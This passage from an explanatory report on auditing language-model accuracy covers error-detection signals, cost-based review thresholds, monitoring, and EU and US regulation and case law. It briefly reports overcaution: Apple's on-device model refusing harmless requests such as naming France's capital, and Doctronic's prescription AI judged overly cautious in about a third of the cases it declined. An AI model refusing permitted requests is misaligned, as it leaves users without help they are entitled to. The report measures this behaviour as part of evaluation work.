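The audit then compared signals that need only one answer with agreement among five answers, measured as in SelfCheckGPT. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Signal | Answers needed | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedges and checks in the reasoning | 1 | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Both combined | 1 | 0.555 | 0.598 |
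| Length of the reply | 1 | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Hedges and checks had worked well on larger reasoning models in the same team's earlier study. Here they added no information beyond the length of the reply. Length itself was useful only in mathematics, where the model works through a problem before answering.

By the bell-curve estimate used earlier, a developer willing to flag 20% of the right trivia answers would catch about 54% of the wrong ones using agreement and 23% using stated confidence. In mathematics, agreement would catch about 62% and length 43%. Measuring length takes no extra work, so a developer of a mathematics app might reasonably start with it.

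Agreement looks even better, at 0.77 and 0.87, when the most common of the five answers is graded. Those figures apply only to an app that shows users that answer.

Token probabilities would be another signal that takes little compute. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of error detectors for small models on devices, includes a score based on them, but Apple's framework doesn't provide them. Checking whether answers agree takes more compute, though a program can compare short final answers directly, without the extra model that semantic entropy needs.

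### The proposed repair

Pandey and colleagues use agreement between answers as a fix that any developer could add. The app samples five answers from the model with some randomness and withholds the result if too few of them match. They chose the threshold on separate questions and tested it on 103 factual ones.

| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 44 | 59 | 0 |
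| Five answers, with disagreement withheld | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The repair raises selective accuracy from 43% to 83% but reduces coverage to 28%. It withholds 74 answers, of which 54 are wrong and 20 are right. Withholding 74 answers at random would have removed about 42 wrong ones and 32 right ones, so agreement does help to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. However, the new accuracy is uncertain because only 29 answers remain, and its 95% range is 65% to 92%.

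If a right answer earns one point, the repair is an improvement whenever a wrong answer loses more than 20/54 of a point, or about 0.37. Most uses would meet that condition. But if a wrong answer loses more than 4.8 points, the app would do better to answer no factual questions, even with the repair. The repaired system uses 515 generations to produce 24 right answers, or about 21 for each, compared with 2.3 before the repair. A phone can run some of them together to save time, but they still drain its battery.

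The paper also reports that ECE falls from 57.2 to 17.2. Because stated confidence is fixed near 100%, both figures are just the percentage of shown answers that are wrong, so the drop isn't a separate benefit.

The repair cut confident inventions on 76 false-premise questions from 57 to 2. But a system that withholds most of its answers will avoid most inventions whether or not it can recognise a false premise, and the repair withheld 72% of all answers to the factual questions. Withholding the same share of answers to the false-premise questions at random would have cut the rate of inventions from 75% to 21%, about three-quarters of the improvement. A more generous comparison uses only the questions that the model could answer, where the repair withheld 45%. General caution would then account for a little under half of the improvement.

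Running the repair on the 150 answerable controls would give a better estimate, but the paper reports no such result. If the repair withheld answers to 10% of them, it would be detecting something about false premises, but if it withheld 70%, the improvement would come mostly from answering fewer questions.

The repair missed only 5 of the 59 wrong factual answers, partly because the model is small and its mistakes vary from one answer to the next. Larger models tend to repeat a greater share of their errors, so a developer who switches to one shouldn't assume that five answers will catch as many.

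### Later versions of the model

Pandey and colleagues didn't record which version of the model or operating system they tested, and they list this as a limitation. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, iOS 26.4 brought a new model in February 2026, along with guardrails meant to block harmless content less often. In June, Apple announced another new model for iOS 27. The 18% refusal rate could therefore describe a system that Apple had already changed by the time the paper appeared in August.

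Developers' complaints suggest that refusals rise as well as fall between versions. A user in the thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* found that one test version of iOS 26 refused to name the capital of France but would answer the same question about Gondor. The next test version answered both. In *Foundation Models*, the developer of a health app reports that iOS 26 would summarize users' own glucose and menstrual data, but an early version of iOS 27 refused every time. People post on forums when something breaks, so we can't tell from these threads how common the failures are.

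Apple reports that its graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model's answers on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3%. It announced a 20-billion-parameter model for its most capable devices at the same time. Neither result for the new models covers calibration or refusals, and graders can prefer a better-written answer that is wrong.

The audit's questions and code are public, and Apple has offered a Python kit for running the model since March 2026, so repeating the work on iOS 27 should be fairly easy. With 310 summaries, the original refusal rate has a 95% range of about 14% to 23%, which is narrow enough that a fall to 5% would be detectable. A repeat should record the version number and run the summaries both with guided generation and in plain text.

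## How a deployer turns audit results into operating rules

The homework service's one-page report lists two missed standards and two unresolved results. The model corrects too few false premises, and pupils would use too many of its wrong answers. The manager could reject the system, launch it without some subjects, let it withhold doubtful answers, or have teachers check those answers first.

### Whether to launch

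Minimum standards become acceptance criteria once the manager agrees to reject any model that misses one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that a weighted average can't replace these criteria, because good results elsewhere can hide a serious failure, as with the agents' safety scores. The manager should therefore compare costs only among the models that meet every standard.

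To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs about 2,995 independent cases without a single error. If the deployer sets five such limits and wants 95% confidence that all of them are met, the auditor needs about 4,600 independent, error-free cases for each.

A deployer who can't collect that many cases before launch can collect them while people still check the system's work. In Utah, Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne creams. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions after the AI has sent them, and then checks at least 10% each month. If the physician finds no serious mistakes, Nolla can rule out a serious mistake rate above about 3% after the first 100 patients and above about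 0.6% after all 500.

In another Utah pilot at this stage, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, but for now a clinician must authorise every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They judged the AI "overly cautious" in 31% of the clinical cases it had declined to renew. The company could make the AI less cautious, but this would add renewals in at most about 9% of all cases (31% of 28%), and some of those might be mistakes.

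### What to leave out

Some requests are easy to recognise and too risky to answer. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, doesn't give personal advice. It also doesn't translate its answers, because the government can't yet guarantee accurate translations, as Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* explains.

Exclusions can also block questions the system should answer. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a pilot in which some users got no answer because of how they phrased their questions. The chatbot's team made it ask for clarification, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, and the team opened the chatbot to all users of the government's app.

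An average treats all errors alike. After the government's AI chatbot launched, the tax expert Dan Neidle asked it whether a pay rise from £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the chatbot said the scheme has no upper income limit. Parents lose eligibility above £100,000, so a family that relied on the reply could lose a lot of money. A deployer can reduce this risk by requiring more certainty for questions where a mistake is expensive.

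### The cost threshold

The rule that set the payroll clerk's threshold for looking things up also works for sending answers to a person. Suppose a wrong answer costs *c*, a human review costs *r*, and an answer has probability *p* of being right. Sending the answer automatically costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average. If the reviewer always corrects mistakes, automatic answering is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*c* < *r*, or *p* > 1 − *r*/*c*.

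With *c* = 100 and *r* = 8, the threshold is 92%. If the system automatically sends an answer with a 95% chance of being right, the average cost is 5, less than the 8 for a review. At 90%, the average cost is 10, so a person should check the answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* traces the rule to work by Chow in 1970.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If a share *e* of answers is still wrong after review, the threshold falls to 1 − *e* − *r*/*c*, which is 88% when *e* = 4%.

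The system can also withhold an answer without involving a person. This makes sense when the user can easily find the answer elsewhere. The table uses invented costs for the homework service and assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Question | Wrong answer | Teacher's check | No answer | Answer automatically above | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date for an essay | 100 | 8 | 3 | 97% | Withhold |
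| How to structure coursework | 100 | 8 | 30 | 92% | Ask a teacher |
| Safety in a chemistry practical | 2,000 | 8 | 50 | 99.6% | Ask a teacher |

A deployer with no usable confidence value can apply an accuracy threshold to whole subjects. If the threshold is 92% and the model gets 97% of history questions right but only 85% of chemistry questions, the deployer can let it answer history questions by itself and send chemistry questions to a teacher.

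### When the confidence values mislead

The rule works only if *p* is close to the real chance that the answer is right. The next table applies the rule to the four imaginary models from the calibration section, each of which gets 63 of 100 questions right. The last column shows the lowest possible cost if the deployer knew how accurate the answers were at each confidence level.

| Stated confidence | Sent automatically at 92% | Cost | Lowest possible cost |
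|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example (95%, 80% or 60%) | 50 | 1,900 | 800 |
| Always 63% | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Always 99% | 100 | 3,700 | 800 |
| 99% when right, 98% when wrong | 100 | 3,700 | 296 |

In the worked example, reviewing every answer costs 800. The system instead sends 50 answers without review because the model gave them at 95% confidence. Of these, 15 are wrong, and the total cost is more than twice that of reviewing everything. Correcting the confidence values fixes this by showing that no answer is safe to send without review.

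For the last model, a threshold between 98% and 99% would send all 63 right answers and leave only 37 for review. No threshold can do this for the two models that always state the same confidence. A deployer can work around poor calibration, but if the signal doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the deployer must either automate everything or review everything.

### Letting the model decide

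A developer might prefer to put the penalty for each kind of error in the prompt and let the model apply the decision rule. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models, including GPT-5.5, on 720 software patches, half of which failed their tests. Each model estimated the chance that a patch would fail, then accepted or rejected it. When the prompt made the penalty for accepting a bad patch ten times the penalty for rejecting a good one, the models' decisions incurred 1.4 to 3.7 times the total penalty of rejecting every patch.

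Part of the problem was that the costs stated in the prompt changed the models' estimates, which should depend only on the evidence. The estimates moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Most of this was ordinary variation between runs, but three of the models clearly moved more than that. When code applied the 10-to-1 rule to estimates from a prompt with equal costs, the total cost fell to between 1.00 and 1.13 times the cost of rejecting everything. The rule then accepted almost no patches, so at those costs none of the models was good enough to approve patches alone. It is still safer to ask the model only for its confidence and apply the cost rule in code.

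Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tested a simpler approach, in which the model may decline to answer but the prompt states no penalties. GPT-4.1 mini was asked 532 yes-or-no factual questions under three instructions. The first required an answer, the second let the model decline questions too vague to answer responsibly, and the third told it to criticise its own reasoning before answering or declining. An error counted as confident if the model rated its chance of being right at 80% or more.

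| | Must answer | May decline | Self-critical, may decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 42.7% | 57.1% |
| Accuracy on those answered | 63.9% | 74.4% | 67.4% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 63.9% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions (calculated) | 36.1% | 10.9% | 18.6% |
| Confident errors, as a share of all questions | 21.1% | 2.8% | 6.4% |

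Allowing the model to decline questions cut confident errors by 87% but all errors by only 70%, because more of the remaining errors came with low stated confidence. Users who don't see the stated confidence get only the 70% reduction. Much of that reduction came from answering fewer questions, since declining the same number at random would have removed 57% of the errors.

If a wrong answer costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a human review, letting the model decline questions and having a person handle those is cheaper than having the model always answer. Above about 3.9 times, having a person handle every question is cheaper still. The self-critical instruction is never the cheapest option, although the model answers more questions with it.

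Okutomi scored the answers in each subject by squared error, treating a declined question as an answer at 50% confidence. The self-critical instruction improved the score by about 0.10 in medical epidemiology and in social statistics, but worsened it by 0.04 to 0.06 in entertainment, literature and technical standards. With only 35 to 64 questions per subject, some of these changes may be due to chance.

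A deployer could use the instruction only in subjects where it helps, but needs graded answers to identify them. The model's error rate when it had to answer predicted well which subjects would improve (a rank correlation of 0.85), partly because the error rate and the improvement are calculated from the same answers. The model's confidence values alone did not predict which subjects would improve.

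Okutomi also tested whether a small disturbance could expose confident errors. In three open models, slightly altering the internal representation of a question had about the same effect whether GPT-4.1 mini's confident answer to it had been right or wrong. However, the test didn't use the open models' own errors. Okutomi alone compiled the questions, so the rates may not carry over to other questions or to newer models.

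### Setting the threshold on the deployer's own cases

A more reliable method is for the deployer to take several hundred recent questions from the service itself, grade the model's answers, and record a signal for each, such as stated confidence or agreement with a second model. Sorting the answers by that signal gives an error–coverage curve, which shows how the error rate changes as the model answers a larger share of the questions. The deployer then picks the point on the curve where wrong answers and withheld answers together do the least harm. The signal doesn't have to be a probability, because the graded answers show how often the model is wrong at each level of the signal.

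As with a calibration correction, the deployer should test the chosen threshold once on separate cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns against loosening the limit to fit the result if the threshold fails.

A better signal of which outputs are likely to be wrong can save reviewers a lot of work. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), clinicians checked a model's classification of 136 patients' treatments. When they chose patients at random, they had to review 82% before the error rate among the rest fell to 5%. Choosing patients by the model's own confidence reduced that to 62%, and the paper's selection method reduced it to 46%.

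When reviewers are scarce, they should check the cases where review saves the most, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) ranks cases by the chance of an error times the cost of that error, minus the cost of review. If a review costs 8, a 30% chance of an error that costs 20 isn't worth checking, but a 5% chance of an error that costs 1,000 is. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that the reviewer must be able to fix the error for the review to be worthwhile.

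### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Selective prediction systems answer some questions and withhold answers to the rest. A threshold that worked on past cases does not guarantee a low error rate on new ones, because the past sample may have contained unusually few errors by chance. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, a method that uses the upper limit of the error rate instead of the measured rate. If the homework service grades 1,000 answers and wants at most 5% of its automatic answers to be wrong, it would choose a threshold that keeps this upper limit at or below 5%.

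| Threshold | Answers sent | Wrong | Measured error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 0.80 | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 5.8% |

The service should choose a threshold of 0.90. At 0.80 the measured error rate is below 5%, but the true rate could easily be above it. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, which methods such as Learn then Test correct for. One simple correction is to fix the list of thresholds in advance, start with the strictest and stop at the first failure. The service can then be 95% confident that the true error rate at the chosen threshold is at most 5%.

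Conformal prediction guarantees that a set of candidate answers will usually include the right one. Suppose a deployer has 99 graded multiple-choice questions and records the model's confidence in the right option for each. The deployer uses the tenth-lowest of these values as a cutoff. For a new question, the system keeps every option whose confidence is at least the cutoff. If the new question resembles the old ones, the confidence in its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99 values, so the set will include that option at least 90% of the time.

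The 90% coverage rate applies to all questions together, so answers sent automatically whenever only one option remains may be wrong more than 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, the sets may miss the right answer 100 times. If 400 sets contain a single option and all 100 misses are among them, a quarter of the automatic answers will be wrong.

Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of loss, including the share of all questions that get a wrong automatic answer. The deployer adds one imaginary question, answered wrongly, to the audit sample before comparing the error rate with the target. At the 0.80 threshold this gives (20 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or 2.1%, which would meet a target of 2.5% on average. Because this limits wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, the share of sent answers that are wrong can be higher.

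All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the graded ones. More precisely, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Harder questions in exam season or a new model version would break this assumption.

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) shows that a threshold can fail badly on unfamiliar cases. The researchers set one threshold for several African languages and applied it to tweets in two languages the model had never seen. The system labelled 9.3% of the Oromo tweets and 16.8% of the Tigrinya tweets automatically. Only 34% and 38% of those labels were right, about the same as guessing among three labels. With separate thresholds based on a few hundred examples per language, the system sent at least 95% of these tweets to people. A homework service that adds a subject should grade a few hundred answers in it before automating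 any.

### A triage system that changed in use

Nurses at the non-profit Noora Health answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp from families in India. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors in use led the organisation to redesign the AI that flags emergencies. In the original system, a language model used a list of danger signs to decide what was an emergency, and nurses could overrule it. The team had tuned it to avoid missing emergencies, and false alarms became a burden. Finding out why it had made a mistake meant reading its reasoning one message at a time.

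In June 2026 the team limited the model to extracting symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy. Rules written by clinicians, instead of the model, now determine whether these amount to an emergency. For example, burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency only if the woman also has a fever. The table compares the two systems on 427 test messages, with counts calculated from the published rates.

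| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught, of 147 | 83 | 119 |
| False alarms | 44 | 73 |
| Share of flags that were false alarms | 35% | 38% |

Although false alarms helped prompt the redesign, the new system raised 29 more of them on the test. It also caught 36 more emergencies, which justifies the extra false alarms when a missed emergency can be fatal. Staff can now trace each mistake to a step and fix it there. In one case, the system missed a pregnant woman's high blood pressure because the rule covered only patients enrolled as high-risk, so the remedy was to widen the rule. Clinicians have added 48 rules since June without having to re-evaluate the whole system.

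In use, the new system has flagged 18.7% of 152,421 messages. Nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as false alarms, less than half the share on the test. Part of the difference is probably real, because the test messages seem to have been harder. The system wrongly flagged 26% of the test messages that weren't emergencies, while it flagged only 18.7% of all live messages, rightly or wrongly. But nurses working under time pressure may also leave some wrong flags uncorrected. The team calls the nurses' corrections a noisy signal and plans to have them checked for accuracy.

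### Monitoring after launch

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on expert workshops and a literature review, found that monitoring still lacks established methods. Experts haven't settled how often to check a system or how much of the checking to automate. But a deployer can combine a few sources of evidence that have different weaknesses.

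The deployer can keep grading random samples of everyday questions, as in the audit. Suppose the homework service normally gets 3% of answers wrong and teachers grade 200 each week. They should expect about 6 errors a week. If the deployer investigates whenever they find 12 or more, chance alone will cause about one false alarm a year. If the true error rate doubles to 6%, the chance of triggering an investigation is slightly better than even in any one week and about 90% within three weeks.

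The sample should include answers the system withheld, because otherwise nobody will notice if the threshold is too strict. Physicians also reviewed the cases that Doctronic's AI had declined to renew, and without those reviews the company would not have learned that some of the decisions were overly cautious. Graders should also judge each case before they see the system's answer. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), the clinician saw the system's output first, and the researchers think this inflated the clinician's agreement with it.

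If a model grader does some of the checking, the grader may also change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the grader regrade a fixed set of human-labelled cases to detect such changes, and having people review fresh cases to check that the grader still suits current use.

User reports cost almost nothing to collect, but they over-represent errors that people can see. Suppose the service gives 1,000 wrong answers and 400 wrongful refusals in a month. Pupils notice a tenth of the wrong answers and all of the refusals, and report 1 in 20 of what they notice. The manager receives 5 reports of wrong answers and 20 of refusals, and might loosen the filters even though wrong answers are more common.

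Refusal logs are more complete, but they don't show which refusals were wrong, so someone has to grade a sample. The logs also miss partial answers that the system didn't record as refusals, and pupils who have stopped asking.

When people make the final decision, the deployer should also measure whether they act on the system's warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool that warns clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya about possible mistakes. After Penda improved the tool and encouraged clinicians to use it, the share of cases that ended with a serious warning unresolved fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without the tool.

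*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* recommends that deployers decide in advance what error rate will make them return to an earlier model or send cases to people. After 12 errors in a week, for example, the homework service could send the affected subject to teachers until someone finds the cause. If the cause is a change to the system, the retesting rules described earlier apply.

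## How regulators and courts can use audit results

If the homework service hands a subject to teachers after 12 errors in a week, it is following a limit its own manager set. Regulators and courts can instead use audit results to hold a company to its legal duties or to the claims in its advertising. The legal question determines what the audit has to show.

| Use | What the official needs to find out | Example |
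|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure | Whether the company has declared its system's accuracy and how it measured it | Article 15 of the EU's AI Act |
| Conformity with a standard | Whether the company follows an agreed procedure or method | EN 18286, a European standard on quality management |
| Action against false claims | Whether an advertised figure misleads customers | Texas and Pieces Technologies, 2024 |
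| Evidence of liability | Whether the company took reasonable care, and whether its error caused a loss | *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 |

### The duty to declare accuracy in the European Union

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it, but the article sets no minimum percentage. According to Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance guide, *Article 15*, therefore treats choosing an accuracy threshold as a judgement that depends on context rather than a yes-or-no check.

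The recital also urges providers to avoid misleading statements, so it is safer to declare the rates of wrong and declined answers alongside the accuracy. Article 15 doesn't mention calibration or needless refusals, but it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. Tests with reworded or misspelled questions are therefore relevant evidence.

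The duty covers only high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, these include systems used in employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. In education, the Act's list covers systems that decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned or monitor exams for cheating. A homework service that only answers questions is probably not high-risk, but it would be if schools used it to mark coursework.

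The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules, partly because the technical standards were late.

| System | When the accuracy duty applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or marking exams | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
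| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

In the regulation, the 2030 deadline appears in the rule about systems already on the market, although Cooley's summary gives it for public-sector systems in general. A public body that buys a newly launched system in 2028 may therefore not have until 2030 to comply.

The duty hasn't started, so no regulator has enforced it. Once it starts, the EU's AI Office will generally supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its questions, so a company that responds with a selective audit report could be fined for that alone.

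### Technical standards

As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission checks that a harmonised standard reflects the law, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. Companies can also comply without following a harmonised standard, but they must then show that they meet the requirements.

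EN 18286, on quality management, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by CEN-CENELEC, the European bodies that wrote the standard, describes it as a practical framework for governing AI and demonstrating conformity. An exam-marking company could follow it by documenting its tests, assigning responsibility for errors and keeping good records. These steps wouldn't show that the company's marks were right, so an official shouldn't accept conformity with EN 18286 as evidence of accuracy.

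The standard on accuracy is at a much earlier stage. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a planned document, prEN 18229-4, with requirements and guidance for every sector. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* records that the German standards body opened its project for the document only on 4 August 2026. The first high-risk rules apply 16 months after that date.

ISO/IEC 23282, a draft standard specifically for language systems, was open for public comment in Germany from 4 September to 4 November 2026. Its table of contents (DIN, 2026) lists sections on answering questions, summarising and systems with several components. It also lists metrics, including accuracy, word-overlap scores and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Calibration, abstention and hallucination do not appear in any heading.

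Word overlap is a poor substitute for checking facts. Suppose a reference summary reads "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and the model writes "The patient is not allergic to penicillin". ROUGE-1, one of the draft's metrics, compares individual words. The model's sentence contains all six words of the reference, so its recall score is perfect, although acting on it could kill the patient.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

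The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them one way to show that they comply.

The code's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for the model's size, intended uses and training energy, among much else, but none for accuracy, calibration or error rates. The law firm Kennedys explains that companies that build on a model can request more information about its capabilities and limitations and get it within 14 days. The homework service could ask how often the model accepts false premises.

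A longer chapter on safety applies only to the most advanced models and concerns systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. The law firm BCLP notes that the code includes "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources of such risks. Developers who sign up to this chapter have to send the AI Office a report that describes:

- the versions of the model on the market and the differences between them;
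- how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation;
- the system prompt and the topics on which the model should refuse;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The five samples are too few to reliably expose a scoring program that marks right answers wrong. If a program misgrades 10% of answers, five random samples will include no misgraded answers 59% of the time, but the AI Office can ask for more samples.

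The code's safety measures also include training a model to refuse certain requests, but that part of the code doesn't require developers to count the harmless requests the model refuses as a result.

### NIST's guidance in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15. NIST, the federal standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Its *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), from July 2024, lists confabulation as one of 12 risks and defines it as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. The definition includes answers that contradict the prompt or the model's own earlier statements. The profile advises organisations to check a system's sources and citations before launch and during use, and not to generalise from narrow or anecdotal tests. It does not specify an acceptable rate of confabulation.

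NIST's newer guidance covers how to test models and report the results. The draft AI 800-2, open for comment until 31 March 2026, is meant to make evaluations valid, transparent and repeatable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages as choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. A companion document, AI 800-3, addresses three common faults in reports. According to NIST, evaluators may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance, or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. A company would commit all three faults if its model scored 90% on 500 chosen questions and it advertised "90% accuracy" without further explanation.

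Official guidance gives less help with deciding whether a result is good enough. The best-practice document from NAAIMES, the international network of evaluators, does not cover interpreting results or testing for refusals. NIST's testing programme with sealed data may eventually help. However, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that process images as well as text, so an official who needs a confabulation rate for a customer-service chatbot will have to get it elsewhere.

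### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rate

American officials can use ordinary consumer law to act against false claims. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company's website claimed rates below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two limits are equal, so a hospital could not have used them to tell how the categories differed.

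In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. The state alleged that the figures Pieces advertised were "likely inaccurate" and, as Troutman Pepper (2024) explains, that the advertising may have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The state did not give a corrected rate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately.

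Outsiders could not settle the argument without the definitions behind the error rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate counted summaries, 1 per 100,000 would mean about 54 summaries with a severe error. If it counted separate statements, and each summary contained 20, the same rate would mean about 1,080 severe errors.

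Such a low rate is also hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 random summaries and find none. At five minutes each, this would take one doctor more than 12 years of full-time work. A company could instead count the errors that hospitals report, but if clinicians noticed and reported only a tenth of all severe errors, the true rate would be ten times the reported rate.

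The settlement involved no payment and lasts five years, though Pieces could ask the state to end it after one. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces has to explain clearly what its advertised metrics mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. A clear explanation lets a hospital ask better questions, but the number could still be wrong because no auditor has to check it.

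### Later enforcement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relied on a test result in its 2025 consumer protection case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, little better than a coin toss if half the texts were AI-written. It also alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The advertised figure might therefore have been roughly right for essays but far too high for the blog posts and web pages that customers wanted to check. The final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detection tools work.

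Failing to test a product can also count against a company. In its case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 under an order that became final in February 2025.

In both cases, the regulator compared the evidence with a specific promise. This kind of enforcement is much harder when a company advertises nothing about accuracy, which is one reason to require disclosure.

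### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Someone who loses money because of a false answer may be able to sue. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused it.

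Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024, holding that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should trust one page of the site more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

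Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that the airline owed the customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, that it made the statement carelessly, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that the customer lost money as a result. An audit could mainly help establish whether a company was careless. A chatbot that is right 98% of the time has still misled the customer who got a wrong answer, but the company can use its tests to show that it took care.

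The same tests can hurt a company that ignores them. Suppose an airline asks its chatbot 200 questions about bereavement fares, and 10 of the answers contradict its policy. Fixing the problem and testing again would give the airline good evidence of care, but if it launches the chatbot anyway, a customer who sues over a wrong answer can use the results to show that it knew of the risk. Not testing is also risky. Air Canada lost its case because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and an airline with no test results would struggle to avoid the same finding.

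The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. In later cases, the result has depended heavily on who relied on the false output and what they had to prove.

### Rulings since Moffatt

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the claim had seen warnings about errors and soon established that it was untrue, and Walters had suffered no financial loss. The court also found that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and it rejected the idea that running a chatbot capable of mistakes is negligent in itself.

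Audits could supply some of the missing evidence. If five comparable products invented accusations in 1% of answers about real people and the defendant's product did so in 15%, a claimant could argue that the defendant had fallen below ordinary practice. The claimant would still have to prove the other parts of the case.

A claimant who wants to stop a false statement may not have to prove carelessness. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated that the campaign group Campact received public money. German law allows such orders without proof of fault, so a low overall error rate would have been little help to xAI.

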